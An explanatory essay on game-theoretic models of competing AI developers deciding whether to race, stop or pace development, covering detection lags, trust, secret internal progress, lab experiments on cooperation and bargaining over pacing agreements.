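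In a war of attrition, a developer that admits it is about to stop racing gives its rival a reason to continue, so it has a reason to hide its willingness to stop. But if each developer would gladly stop provided the other did, hiding this is self-defeating, since each may be racing only because it believes the other will never stop.

### When knowing more makes a race safer

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, knowing how far rivals have got can make a race more dangerous. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) shows that such knowledge has opposing effects. Competitors may compete less if they discover that they are far apart, but may cut corners to get ahead if they discover that they are close.

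In the model from the 2022 draft by Emery and colleagues, two developers each choose a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is also the chance that their system will work without disaster if they win. A developer's performance is its capability minus its level of safety, so dropping all precautions adds 1 to its performance. Suppose the better performer always wins, and a developer loses 90 percent of the value of a safe outcome if its rival wins instead. If both know that the leader is ahead by 0.3 in capability, the leader chooses a safety level of one third, and the chance of disaster is 67 percent. With a lead of 0.6, the chance falls to 33 percent. With a lead of 0.9 or more, the leader can take every precaution.

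This example assumes that even the slightest performance lead wins the race. Emery and colleagues relax that assumption with a parameter, m, that measures how decisive a lead is. When m is 1, a performance lead of 0.1 gives a developer a 52 percent chance of winning. The same lead gives it a 65 percent chance when m is 6 and an 88 percent chance when m is 20. In their main simulation, public knowledge of capabilities was more dangerous than private knowledge only when m was above 6.

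When a race is less decisive, cutting corners improves a developer's odds of winning by less. Developers that know they are far apart then become much more careful, and only those that are nearly level continue to take large risks. If capabilities are private, a developer never learns that it is far ahead or behind, so it has less reason to become more careful. The American atomic bomb project went ahead despite some physicists' fears, partly because the government did not know how far Germany had got. Yet the draft notes that the project kept taking unnecessary risks after it was clear that Germany would lose the war, so better information might not have slowed it.

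Whether AI developers should reveal their capabilities therefore depends on how progress happens. If it comes mainly from adding computing power to known methods, a small lead is likely to be decisive, and revealing that two developers are evenly matched could be dangerous. If it depends on unpredictable discoveries, openness is more likely to help. But developers in the model cannot watch their rivals and quit, so it applies to how carefully they race, not how long.

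Sorokin and Winter ask what happens when each side learns more about its own prize. In their model, the side that concedes gets a safe payoff of 1, and the other gets 1 plus its prize. If a disaster comes first, both get nothing. Their main example is international conflict, but the model also fits a contest over who stops first when the main downside of racing is the risk of disaster.

The rule T(v) applies again, with accumulated hazard in place of time. A side with a prize of 0.5 is willing to stay until the cumulative chance of disaster reaches 18 percent. A side with a prize of 0.9 is willing to stay until it reaches 75 percent, although its rival will usually concede long before then.

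If each side's prize is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1 and each side knows only the average, the contest ends without disaster 80 percent of the time. If each side knows its own prize exactly, it ends without disaster 87 percent of the time. With prizes of up to 10, the same change in knowledge raises the chance of avoiding disaster from 29 to 53 percent. A side that learns it has little to gain leaves earlier, and one that learns it has much to gain stays longer, but disaster becomes less likely overall because the contest ends as soon as either side leaves. Larger prizes make disaster more likely because both sides accept more danger.

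The chance of disaster does not depend on how hazardous each month of the contest is. If the monthly hazard doubles, both sides leave in half the time and bear the same total risk. This result holds only if both sides know the hazard, and AI developers disagree widely about it. A developer that underestimates the danger would stay too long.

Self-knowledge is also less certain to help when only one side has it. A small improvement in one side's self-knowledge brings half the gain of improving both sides' if the two start out alike, but it can make disaster more likely if they start out unequal.

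In a contest over who deploys first, developers would hold back for less time if each knew how much it stood to gain from waiting. Suppose that two developers each lose $1 million a month by holding back, and that deploying second is worth between zero and $12 million more than deploying first. If each knows only the average, $6 million, they hold back for three months on average. If each learns only its own figure, they hold back for two, because a developer with little to gain from waiting knows this and deploys sooner.

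## What if each developer would stop only if its rival stopped?

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, said "I think so" when asked whether he would support a pause that every competitor joined. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, agreed, but added that it is "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". Fudenberg and Koh quote both at the start of *Racing to Ruin*, a paper on why companies that would all rather stop might carry on. In their model, whether the companies stop depends on how soon each would learn that the other had stopped, and on how likely it thinks the other is to stop at all.

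The model has two firms that start level and advance their technology at the same steady speed. Either can stop, but only for good, because rebuilding teams and infrastructure after a halt would cost too much. Each firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. Advancing the frontier (the more advanced of the two technologies) creates a hazard of disaster, which would permanently end both firms' profits. The hazard comes from developing the technology, not using it, so it lasts until both firms have stopped. They then keep earning from what they have built.

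### How far the firms go when each can see the other stop

A firm whose rival has already stopped can keep its current profit indefinitely by stopping too. If it advances a little further instead, it raises all its future profits by some percentage but risks losing them all. So it should continue as long as the growth rate of its profit exceeds the disaster hazard. If progress adds 50 percent a year to its profit, for example, it continues when the hazard is 30 percent a year and stops once the hazard reaches 50 percent.

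The ceiling is the level of technology at which a firm would stop if its rival had just stopped at the same level. Fudenberg and Koh prove that if each firm immediately sees when the other stops, neither goes past this ceiling.

Suppose both firms are still racing when they reach the ceiling. The hazard now outweighs the growth in profit even for a firm whose rival has stopped, so if one firm stops, the other will stop immediately. Each firm therefore knows that by stopping it would keep its present profit free of risk. Racing on would be worse even in the best case, where the firm advances while its rival stands still, so both firms stop.

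Game theorists call this reasoning backward induction because it starts with the last firm left and works back. It also works for more than two firms. The last firm would stop if it were alone, so the second-to-last can safely stop, and so on.

The height of the ceiling depends on how much a firm gains from being ahead. In Fudenberg and Koh's "score contest" example, a firm's profit is its market share multiplied by the value of the market, which grows with the firm's own technology at rate b. The share depends on the firm's lead and on a number g, which measures rivalry. When g is 0, each firm gets half the market regardless of its lead, and when g is 1, a lead of one unit of technology gives the leader 73 percent.

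For two firms that are level, a small advance raises profit at the rate b through the larger market and g/2 through the larger share. The hazard starts at h and grows at rate k, so it is h × e^(kt) after t units of progress. The firms reach the ceiling when the two sides are equal:

b + g/2 = h × e^(kt), and so t = (1/k) × log((b + g/2)/h).

With k = 0.4, b = 0.3 and h = 0.2, the ceiling is about 1.0 without rivalry and about 3.5 when g is 1. Adding up the hazard on the way to the ceiling gives the chance that disaster comes before the firms reach it.

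| Rivalry, g | Starting hazard, h | Ceiling | Chance of disaster before the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 22% |
| 1 | 0.2 | 3.5 | 78% |
| 1 | 0.4 | 1.7 | 63% |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0% |

A definite ceiling therefore does not make development safe. With rivalry, the firms coordinate perfectly on stopping at 3.5, but in nearly four cases out of five disaster occurs before they reach it. The table also shows that a technology that is more dangerous at the start can be less likely to end in disaster, because the firms stop much sooner.

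If the two firms could bind themselves to stop together, they would stop at 1.0 even when g is 1. When both advance at the same pace neither gains any share, so the g/2 drops out. This divides the race into three stretches:

- Up to 1.0, both firms prefer racing together to stopping together. A comment under *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* describes a similar zone at very low levels of risk and calls it deadlock.
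- Between 1.0 and 3.5, they are in a prisoner's dilemma. Both would gain by stopping together, but if one stopped at 1.0, the other would go on to about 2.3 and raise its share to 79 percent.
- Beyond 3.5, each firm wants to stop if its rival does, and the problem is one of coordination.

Hassabis's and Amodei's statements would be true in either of the last two stretches, because a firm in either would welcome a pause that bound everyone. A firm in the prisoner's dilemma would break a pause that nobody enforced, while a firm beyond the ceiling would not want to continue once it saw its rival stop. So a chief executive's support for a joint pause does not reveal whether the company would stop without enforcement if its rivals did.

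The firms do not always reach the ceiling. In the score contest, when g is above about 1.8, one firm may stop early and let the other lead. A leader that is far ahead already has most of the market and little left to win, so it soon stops too. In effect, the firm that stops first trades market share for a lower chance of disaster.

### When news of a stop arrives late

Backward induction fails if a firm can stop without its rival noticing. Fudenberg and Koh add a detection lag of random length. News that a rival has stopped is always accurate, but a firm that has heard nothing cannot tell whether its rival is still racing or has already stopped. If news arrives at a rate of 2 a year, the average lag is six months.

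During the lag, the firm that stopped first loses customers to its rival, which is still advancing, and it still faces the disaster hazard.

In the paper's numerical example, the discount rate is 0.1 and the disaster hazard is 1, which means a 63 percent chance of disaster within a year if time is measured in years. A firm's own progress raises its profit at a rate of 0.5, and its rival's progress lowers it at a rate of 0.25. The hazard exceeds the growth in profit from the start, so the ceiling is zero, and with instant news both firms would stop at once.

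The value of each course of action, measured in years of current profit, is one divided by the rate at which the profit stream shrinks:

- Racing forever: 1/(0.1 + 1 − 0.5 + 0.25) = 1.18
- Stopping while the rival never does: 1/(0.1 + 1 + 0.25) = 0.74
- Stopping together: 1/0.1 = 10

A firm that stops first starts with the 0.74 and moves up to the value of a joint stop when its rival hears the news. If news arrives at rate n, stopping first is worth

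0.74 + 9.26 × n/(n + 1.35).

This equals 1.18, the value of racing forever, when n is 1/15. If news arrives more slowly than that, racing forever can be an equilibrium. Each firm keeps going because it expects the other to, and disaster is certain to come eventually. Equilibria in which both firms stop also exist at these rates, but the model doesn't guarantee that the firms will reach one. If news arrives faster than 1/15, both firms stop at some point in every equilibrium of this example.

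A rate of 1/15 means an average lag of fifteen years, far longer than any AI company could plausibly hide that it had stopped its research. In general, the threshold rate is the discount rate times the firm's own gain, divided by the hazard minus that gain plus the erosion. Lowering the hazard almost to 0.5, the lowest level at which the firms would want to stop together, only shortens the critical lag to about five years. In this example, a delay in learning that a rival has stopped is unlikely to cause an endless race by itself.

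It does cause a war of attrition. Each firm would like both to stop, but would rather stop second, after the news has come.

| Average lag | Value of stopping first | Value of stopping second | Prize for outlasting the rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 4.7 | 6.9 | 2.2 |
| 1 month | 9.1 | 9.6 | 0.5 |
| 1 week | 9.8 | 9.9 | 0.1 |

The prize here is only the lead that a firm builds before it learns that its rival has stopped, whereas the ferry route had a fixed value. That lead is smaller when the news arrives sooner, but each month in which both keep racing costs each firm about 0.6 years of profit, whatever the lag. Faster news therefore makes both concede sooner, since a firm will not hold out for long at a fixed cost to win a tiny prize.

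Fudenberg and Koh prove that when news is fast enough, the frontier overshoots the ceiling by an average distance at most proportional to the lag. In the example, their formula applies to average lags of less than about twenty days. With a lag of one week, the average overshoot is at most five months of development, which at this hazard means up to a one-in-three chance of disaster. With a lag of one day, the average overshoot is at most fifteen days and the chance of disaster at most 4 percent. The real overshoot may be much smaller, since these are worst cases across all equilibria.

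### When the rival might never stop

So far each firm has been sure that its rival would stop under the right conditions. Now suppose the rival might never stop. Fudenberg and Koh call such a firm "crazy", though it could be a sane company that thinks the hazard is negligible. Trust here means only the belief that a rival is willing to stop, not that it is honest or well-meaning.

The firms could stop in two ways. In simultaneous stopping, each firm stops on the date it expects the other to stop, without waiting for proof. In sequential stopping, one firm stops alone and relies on the other to follow after learning of the stop. Either way, a firm that stops loses 0.44 if its rival never does, getting 0.74 instead of 1.18.

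Suppose a firm puts the odds that its rival is willing to stop at 0.09, a probability of about 8 percent. The rival is then about eleven times as likely to be one that never stops. Stopping loses the firm 0.44 against a rival that never stops, so it must gain the firm at least 0.44/0.09, or about 4.9, against a willing one to make up for that risk.

In simultaneous stopping, both firms agree to stop on the same date, but a firm can instead keep racing until it learns that its rival has really stopped. If the rival did stop on the date, the firm runs a needless risk of disaster in the meantime. Stopping on the date is worthwhile only if the loss from that risk is more than 4.8. In sequential stopping, one firm stops first, and its alternative is to race forever. Stopping first is worthwhile only if the firm gains more than 4.8 when its rival follows.

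| Average lag | Cost of waiting for proof, if the rival has stopped | Gain from stopping first, if the rival follows | What can happen at odds of 0.09 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 months | 5.6 | 1.2 | Both stop together, or both race forever |
| 12 months | 3.1 | 3.5 | Both race forever |
| 6 months | 1.9 | 5.1 | One stops and the other follows |

With a lag of forty months, waiting for proof is so dangerous that a firm would rather stop on trust that its rival is stopping too. With a lag of a year, the danger is small enough that each firm prefers to wait, but if both wait, neither stops and no proof arrives. A year is also too long for either firm to risk stopping first, though six months is short enough. Faster detection therefore prevents the firms from stopping together once the news rate passes about 0.43 a year, and allows them to stop one after the other once it passes about 1.79. Between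 those rates neither firm stops, and disaster is certain.

A monitoring scheme that cut the detection lag from three years to one could thus do harm, while one that cut it to six months would help. But this reversal occurs only within a narrow range of trust, which in the example means that the firm puts the chance that its rival is willing to stop at between about 7 and 12 percent. Above that range, the firms have some way of stopping at any speed of detection, and below it there is no joint stop for faster detection to eliminate.

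Fudenberg and Koh divide trust into three zones, whose boundaries depend on the news rate:

- With low trust, both firms race forever in every equilibrium.
- With intermediate trust, stopping together and racing forever are both equilibria. Neither firm will go first.
- With high trust, a firm will go first if it thinks its rival is likely to hold out, so racing forever is no longer certain in any equilibrium.

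In the high zone, the chance that two willing firms race forever is at most the square of the ratio of the zone's lower boundary to the actual odds. This bound is weak when the odds are close to the boundary. At odds of 0.09 and a lag of six months, the boundary is 0.086, so the chance could be as high as 90 percent. With no lag, it could still be 30 percent. In another equilibrium, one particular firm stops first and the other follows, so they don't race forever. But as with the ferry companies, something besides the payoffs has to determine which firm stops first.

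With instant news, each firm need only believe there is a 5 percent chance that the other is willing to stop, because stopping together is worth more than eight times as much as racing. The example violates the paper's condition that the discount rate exceed the own gain minus the erosion, because the rate is 0.1 and the difference is 0.25. The values remain finite because the hazard is so high. Raising the discount rate to 0.3 satisfies the condition and changes the results little, with a required chance of 11 percent and a critical lag of five years.

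Firms need more trust in each other to stop when the technology is less dangerous. If the hazard is 0.6 instead of 1, with the original discount rate, the minimum chance that the rival will also stop rises from 5 to 13 percent. A firm then loses more by stopping alone, because racing is less likely to destroy it. Trust would therefore matter most while the danger still looked moderate.

### What the model leaves out

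The ceiling theorem holds for any number of firms, but it assumes that only the most advanced technology creates risk. If each firm still racing adds to the hazard, the last one left faces less danger than the whole group did and has more reason to continue. Fudenberg and Koh show that the ceiling then depends on the hazard a single firm creates alone. In the score contest, if one firm creates half the hazard that two do, the ceiling rises from 3.5 to 5.2. They also suspect that one firm stopping could embolden the remaining firms by making the race safer for them.

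Each extra firm is also one more that might be unwilling to stop. If each of five rivals independently has a 90 percent chance of being willing to stop, the chance that all five are willing is 59 percent.

Real developers are also rarely level with each other. In the score contest with g = 1, a firm two units behind would raise its profit at a rate of 1.18 by advancing, compared with 0.42 for the leader. A permanent stop would also fix the laggard's share at 12 percent. The leader would therefore be ready to stop much earlier than the laggard, as Roussel and colleagues also found for unequal states. A mutual stop might then require paying the laggard or letting it catch up first.

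Disagreement about the danger is a more serious problem. In the model, both firms know the hazard exactly. If one firm instead believed the hazard was half its true level, it would continue to about 4.4 after its rival stopped at 3.5. That firm would be acting rationally given its belief, but its rival would be right not to rely on it. Better monitoring of who has stopped would not help with this, but shared evidence about the hazard might, because it could persuade a firm to stop that otherwise never would.

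The firms also care only about profit. A disaster costs them only their future income, even if it kills people who had no part in the race. If each firm instead counted the harm to others as equal to the value of its own business, it would act as if the hazard were twice as high. The ceiling in the score contest would fall from 3.5 to 1.7, and the chance of disaster before the ceiling would halve, from 78 to 39 percent. Amodei gave a reason other than profit when he said that a joint pause "would be better for the world". But other motives, such as national pride, can lengthen a race.

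A more valuable market does not always lengthen the race, even when profit is the only motive. In one version of Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms sell the same product and progress lowers their costs. A larger market makes both stop earlier, because firms that already earn large margins gain proportionally less from further savings. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found the opposite: firms race once the market is large enough. A likely reason for the difference is that firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model risk profits they already have, while firms in the other model compete for a system that nobody has built yet. AI companies do both, so the effect of a growing market on their willingness to stop is unclear.

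The ceiling holds only if a firm that stops can never resume. That is a strong assumption for companies that could keep their staff and computers through a pause.

The assumption that changes the results most is that the risk ends when development does. Fudenberg and Koh also consider a technology that remains dangerous once it exists, with a hazard that stays at the highest level reached. A firm that stops then still bears that hazard. Stopping spares it only the further increase, so the rule becomes to stop when

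growth rate of profit ≤ growth of the hazard per unit of time / (discount rate + hazard).

A high but flat hazard cannot stop the race under this rule, because the right-hand side is zero. A hazard that grows by 0.4 of its own level per unit of progress, as in the score contest, cannot stop it either, because the right-hand side never exceeds 0.4, while two tied firms with g = 1 gain at a rate of 0.8. The ceiling of 3.5 therefore disappears, and the model sets no other limit on the frontier.

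In this case, making the technology more dangerous by a fixed amount at every level prolongs the race. Suppose the discount rate is 0.1 and the hazard is rising by 0.05 a year. If the hazard is now 0.4, the right-hand side is 0.1, and a firm whose profit would grow by 8 percent a year should stop. If the hazard is 0.9, the right-hand side is 0.05, and the same firm should carry on because it expects to lose its business soon anyway and has little to protect.

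AI development probably involves both kinds of risk. Ending training and internal testing prevents accidents during that work, but it doesn't remove the systems already in use or any copies that thieves have made. A warning about AI could therefore give a developer that cares only about profit a reason to stop, if it is evidence that the next system would be dangerous to build, or a reason to continue, if it is evidence that existing systems may already be enough to cause a disaster whatever anyone does next.

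## Can restraint last if either side can resume?

In *Racing to Ruin*, stopping was permanent, and late news that a rival had stopped led to a war of attrition. Fudenberg and Koh let firms resume in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, which appeared in September 2026, the same month Amodei publicly argued for pacing the frontier. In this model, the freedom to resume can support restraint, because a firm that catches its rival cheating can respond by racing again.

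### Racing against a moving safety threshold

Two firms each choose a speed at every moment, from zero (a pause) to one (racing). The safety threshold is the level of capability that safety research and institutions can handle, and it advances at a fixed speed g between zero and one. There is no danger while the capability frontier is at or below the threshold. Above it, both firms face a risk of disaster at every moment, which stays the same or grows as the frontier gets further ahead of the threshold. A disaster ends both firms' profits.

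Existing systems remain dangerous for a time after a pause above the threshold. In *Racing to Ruin*, a risk that continued after development stopped could remove any reason to stop. Here, though, safety work continues during a pause, so a firm that waits can expect the danger to pass.

Each unit of a firm's own progress raises its profit by a, and each unit of its rival's progress lowers it by a smaller amount, b. Pacing means moving along the threshold at speed g, and racing produces 1 − g more progress per unit of time. If both firms race instead of pacing, each firm's profit grows faster by (1 − g)(a − b). If only one firm switches from pacing to racing, its profit grows faster by (1 − g)a, because its rival's progress doesn't change.

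In their main theorem, Fudenberg and Koh use these two gains as cutoffs for the effective hazard. This is the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold as valuable as it is under the true, changing hazard.

| Effective hazard | What can happen in equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(a − b) | Both firms race, and permanent pacing is impossible |
| From (1 − g)(a − b) to (1 − g)a | Racing and pacing are both equilibria |
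| Above (1 − g)a | Pacing is an equilibrium, and always racing is not |

In these equilibria, each firm looks only at the current levels of capability and safety, and ignores how they came about.

Suppose that a is 2, b is 1, g is 0.5 and the discount rate is 3. These rates can apply to any unit of time. If the unit is a decade, a racing firm raises its own profit at 20 percent a year and lowers its rival's at 10 percent, and both discount the future at 30 percent a year. The cutoffs are 0.5 and 1, or hazards of 5 and 10 percent a year. With an effective hazard of 0.9, or 9 percent a year, the firms are in the middle range. The value of each outcome, in decades of current profit, is:

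- Pacing together: 1/(3 − 0.5) = 0.400
- Racing together: 1/(3 − 1 + 0.9) = 0.345

Both firms would rather pace, but neither can bring that about by slowing down alone. Suppose one firm is at the threshold, slightly ahead of a rival that always races. If the leader slows to the speed of safety, the rival catches up after two years without danger, and the race resumes with the firms level. The slowdown is worth 0.340 to the leader, slightly less than the 0.345 it would get by racing from the start. If the rival would pace after catching up, the slowdown would be worth 0.370, and the leader would do better to slow down. A firm that is level with a racing rival has even less reason to slow, because the rival would then set the frontier and the hazard would stay the same.

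This is a coordination problem and not a war of attrition, so once both firms are pacing, their restraint can last indefinitely.

To reach mutual restraint, the leader may have to give up its lead. In the pacing equilibrium, the leader slows or pauses while the firm behind races to catch up, and then the two advance together. If the hazard above the threshold is a constant 9 percent a year, a leader at the threshold will wait for a rival that can catch up within about six years. If catching up would take longer, the leader prefers to race and keep its lead.

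Restraint must also begin before the frontier is far above the threshold. With the same figures, two equally advanced firms that have already passed the threshold will pause only if safety can catch up within about fifteen months. If it would take longer, they race, because they would lose too much growth by pausing and would still face the hazard during the pause.

### What makes pacing easier

Faster safety progress lowers both cutoffs, because a firm that keeps pace with safety gives up less growth. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.75, the cutoffs fall to 2.5 and 5 percent a year, and a constant hazard of 9 percent then rules out the equilibrium in which both firms always race. Faster safety progress also makes racing less dangerous, because the frontier pulls away from the threshold more slowly. Fudenberg and Koh prove that this second effect never outweighs the first in their model. But if the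 hazard starts at zero and rises slowly with distance, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as a racing firm.

A higher hazard also favours pacing. A worse disaster had the opposite effect in Tan's model, where each side expected the other to deploy regardless. Here, a firm that slows down may lead its rival to slow down as well.

Patience helps sustain restraint when the hazard grows during the race, because a patient firm gives more weight to the dangerous later years. An impatient firm cares mostly about the early years, when the frontier is barely above the threshold. If the hazard is constant above the threshold, patience doesn't affect the cutoffs.

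All this depends on both firms being able to see the threshold and knowing how fast it moves. In practice, developers disagree about how much capability is safe. A firm that places the threshold higher than its rival would appear to the rival to be cheating, even though it believed it was staying within the threshold. Developers also partly choose how fast safety work proceeds, which the model leaves out.

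### How the threat of renewed racing works

Firms may also base their choices on past conduct. Under a "grim trigger", both firms pace until either one races, and then both race forever. Fudenberg and Koh show that when the hazard never exceeds (1 − g)a, a grim trigger can support permanent pacing if and only if each firm values pacing together at least as much as racing together.

The threat is credible because racing is a firm's best reply to a rival that races. In the middle range, the dangerous equilibrium therefore helps sustain the safe one. Above the upper cutoff, a firm might not want to carry out the threat, but pacing no longer depends on it.

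A firm that pauses on its own still has some protection, because its rival has reason to be careful too. The rival becomes the leader and controls the risk of disaster, but it would lose its own profits if one happened. Fudenberg and Koh use this argument to calculate an upper limit on the chance of disaster by any given date. The limit holds only if firms are impatient enough and developing safely is more than half as fast as racing.

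Cooperation between the firms can endanger the public. If profits grow quickly enough compared with the discount rate and the hazard, both firms can earn more by taking turns to race above the threshold than by pacing. Each waits while the other advances, and the threat of an all-out race keeps them to the schedule. This arrangement exposes the public to a risk that pacing would avoid.

### Secret progress before deployment

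A developer can break a pacing agreement long before anyone outside notices, because it can train a more capable system and keep it in-house. Fudenberg and Koh model this with a fixed lag, L, between developing a capability and deploying it. In the model, the system earns money, creates risk and becomes visible to the rival only once it is deployed.

A firm that secretly starts racing gains a lead of L × (1 − g) before its rival can respond. The rival then races too, but it never makes up the lost ground. The critical lag is the one at which cheating is worth exactly as much as pacing. With a constant hazard of 0.9 in the earlier example, the value of cheating is

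0.417 − 0.072 × e^(−2.4L).

With no lag, cheating is worth 0.345, the same as racing together. Its value reaches 0.400, the value of pacing, when the lag L is 0.61, or about six years. By then the cheater's lead makes its profit 36 percent higher than if the two were level.

| Hazard above the threshold, per year | Longest lag at which pacing can last |
|---|---|
| 5% | None |
| 6% | 0.9 years |
| 7% | 2.0 years |
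| 8% | 3.5 years |
| 9% | 6.1 years |
| 10% or more | No limit |

Secrecy does the most harm when the danger is only just high enough for the firms to prefer pacing. The critical lag is also shorter in a faster-moving industry. If every rate in the example were ten times as high, the critical lag at the equivalent of a 9 percent hazard would be about seven months instead of six years. A developer could then profit from breaking the arrangement if it kept its systems in-house for most of a year.

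In *Racing to Ruin*, faster news could sometimes prevent firms from stopping together, but in the pacing model a shorter lag never hurts. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms could benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for instance by letting an outside evaluator such as METR work inside the company. Such openness makes pacing possible but does not guarantee it. If there is any lag, it remains an equilibrium for both firms to race at every level of risk, meaning that neither could gain by changing its plan alone.

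### How people respond when they can react quickly

There is good experimental evidence that quick reactions support restraint. In *A Continuous Dilemma*, Friedman and Oprea (2012) had pairs of students play a prisoner's dilemma for 60 seconds, then change partners and play again. Players could switch between cooperating and defecting whenever they liked, and their earnings accumulated continuously. Each earned at a rate of 10 while both cooperated and 4 or 8 while both defected. A player who defected alone earned 14 or 18, and the other earned nothing.

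In continuous play, the median pair spent 89 percent of the time in mutual cooperation. When the minute consisted of eight rounds, so players had to wait 7.5 seconds to respond, the figure fell to 25 percent. When each player made a single choice for the whole minute, it was zero. Quick reactions also made the payoffs matter less. Across the four sets of payoffs, median cooperation ranged from 81 to 93 percent in continuous play, but from zero to 75 percent with eight rounds.

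Standard theory predicts no cooperation in any of these games, because both players know when the minute ends and, by backward induction, should defect from the start. Friedman and Oprea explain the results by supposing that people accept small losses. A player who cooperates for too long loses only until they can react, which took a median of 0.6 seconds, while one who defects too early may lose the benefits of cooperation for the rest of the minute.

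This explanation predicts that cooperation falls in a straight line as the reaction lag grows. For one set of payoffs, the predicted share of time in cooperation is 1 − 4.24 × the lag, where the lag is a fraction of the whole period. With eight rounds, the predicted share is 47 percent, and the observed median was 50 percent. In further sessions with two or four rounds, players never established cooperation. With sixty rounds, cooperation came close to its level in continuous play.

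The effect of a detection lag therefore depends on how much of the whole contest it takes up. If a race between AI developers lasted five years, a lag of seven or eight months would correspond to the eight-round game, in which the outcome depended heavily on the payoffs.

Being able to switch back and forth also helped pairs start cooperating and recover from lapses. Of the pairs that did not begin in mutual cooperation, 95 percent reached it, typically within three seconds, since the player who cooperated first risked very little. When someone defected before the last ten seconds, the pair went back to cooperating in 85 percent of cases, whereas players following a grim trigger strategy would never have cooperated again.

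However, a student who defected gained no lasting advantage, because earnings depended only on what both players were doing at that moment. An AI developer that cheats keeps its lead after its rival finds out, so the experiment may overstate how well fast detection would work between developers.

### Simulated AI races

In a more recent experiment, a player's lead carried over from round to round. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired people who chose between safe and unsafe development in each round. Safe development moved a player forward by one step, while unsafe development moved them one and a half and gave a higher immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each one. Whoever was ahead at the end won a prize, but could lose everything in a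 setback. The chance of a setback rose with the share of unsafe choices, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent.

People chose the unsafe option just as often when the maximum risk was 90 percent as when it was 60 percent. Their attitudes to risk, measured separately, did not predict their choices either. The rival's last move predicted them better. In the most detailed analysis, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high after the rival had made one. The evidence that people took more risks when behind was weaker. Fernández Domingos and Han had not planned these last analyses in advance, so their results are less certain than the finding about risk levels.

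The rules may explain why the higher risk made so little difference. In a race of nine rounds, the average length, two players who always choose the safe option share a prize of 100 and get 59 points each. If one player makes a single unsafe choice and the other does not respond, the first player wins the whole prize. The first player's expected payoff is then 103 points when the maximum risk is 60 percent and 99 when it is 90 percent, so a single unsafe choice is attractive at either level.

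The result supports the assumption that people respond to a rival's actions, which both pacing and the threat of renewed racing require. It does not contradict Fudenberg and Koh's finding that higher risk favours pacing, because a setback in this game harms only the player who took the risks.

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had language models play the same game and compared their choices with those of the human players. Over the first five rounds, people chose the unsafe option 56 percent of the time. The rates for seven models ranged from 17 percent for GPT-5-nano to 83 percent for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, with Claude Sonnet 5 at 22 percent and Claude Opus 5 at 33 percent.

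Players with similar averages could behave differently. GPT-5.4-nano, at 54 percent, was close to the human average, but the rival's last move accounted for only 7 percent of the information that helped to predict its choices, compared with 48 percent for people. Claude Sonnet 5 was much more cautious than people on average, but the rival's last move accounted for 51 percent of the information that helped to predict its choices.

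These numbers are poor evidence of how AI systems would handle a real race. When Pham and colleagues tested a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on the game, it recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out how a move changed the state of play only 22 percent of the time. Telling a model to be risk-seeking instead of cautious also raised its rate of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points. A developer that used such simulations to predict its rivals' behavior might therefore mostly measure the effect of its own prompts.

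### When the terms are in dispute

So far, the terms of pacing have been fixed, and the firms have only had to decide whether to accept them. Real developers would have to agree on whether the leader must wait for the others, how to measure capability, and who may inspect whom. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, argues that the conditions that make an agreement easy to enforce can make it harder to reach.

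In Fearon's model, two states first bargain over which of two deals to adopt, then play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which either can cheat. The deal is easier to enforce if the states care more about the future and detect cheating sooner. But the bargaining is a war of attrition in which each side holds out for the deal it prefers, and each has more reason to hold out if the deal will last.

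Suppose two developers earn nothing while they race. If they agree to pace themselves, the one that gets its preferred terms earns $6 million a year and the other earns $5 million. At a discount rate of 10 percent, the extra $1 million a year has a present value of $10 million, and each year of delay costs a developer the $5 million it could have earned by accepting its rival's terms. Each side therefore concedes at a rate of 0.5 per year, and the average wait until one of them concedes is one year. At a discount rate of 1 percent, the extra $1 million a year is worth $100 million and the average wait is ten years. As the discount rate approaches zero, the average wait grows without limit.

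Fearon's states do not risk a common disaster while they bargain. If developers do face such a risk, say 9 percent a year until they agree and zero afterwards, patience has a second effect, because a patient developer puts more value on the future profits it could lose.

| Discount rate | Average wait with no hazard | Average wait with a 9% hazard, if no disaster intervenes | Chance of disaster before agreement |
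|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 year | 6 months | 5% |
| 5% | 2 years | 9 months | 6% |
| 1% | 10 years | 12 months | 8% |

Even for extremely patient developers, the average wait never exceeds about thirteen months. A shared danger therefore limits the delay that Fearon describes, as long as both sides believe the danger is real. A developer that thinks the danger is negligible would hold out much longer and would tend to get its way.

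Private information produces similar delays. In a version of the model where neither state knows how much the other suffers without a deal, the average delay is about 1.1 divided by the discount rate, or about eleven years when the rate is 10 percent a year.

Fearon concedes that the model allows only two deals. If the sides can propose any compromise and know each other's costs, theory usually predicts that they will agree immediately, although long standoffs remain possible when costs are private. Developers could split many of their differences, for example by letting a laggard close half the gap, so their bargaining may be less all-or-nothing than the model implies.

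Fearon cites studies of trade and economic negotiations in which the main obstacle was who would make concessions, and fear of cheating played little part. But governments seldom negotiate seriously over an agreement they expect to be unenforceable, so these studies leave out most cases in which cheating was the problem. If AI developers began arguing seriously over the terms of a pacing agreement, that would likewise suggest they thought enforcement was feasible.

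Deadlines helped only when they were binding. In the Kennedy Round of trade talks, negotiators made the key concessions in May 1967, just before the American government's authority to negotiate ran out. Earlier deadlines that they had set themselves had achieved little. In Fearon's model, the sides agree sooner on a deal whose benefits will be short-lived, because they gain less by holding out for better terms. Developers might therefore settle on a one-year pacing agreement faster than on a permanent one. But they would also know when it was due to expire, and might stop cooperating shortly before then, as most of Friedman and Oprea's pairs did in the last few seconds.

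## What do strikes show about holding out?

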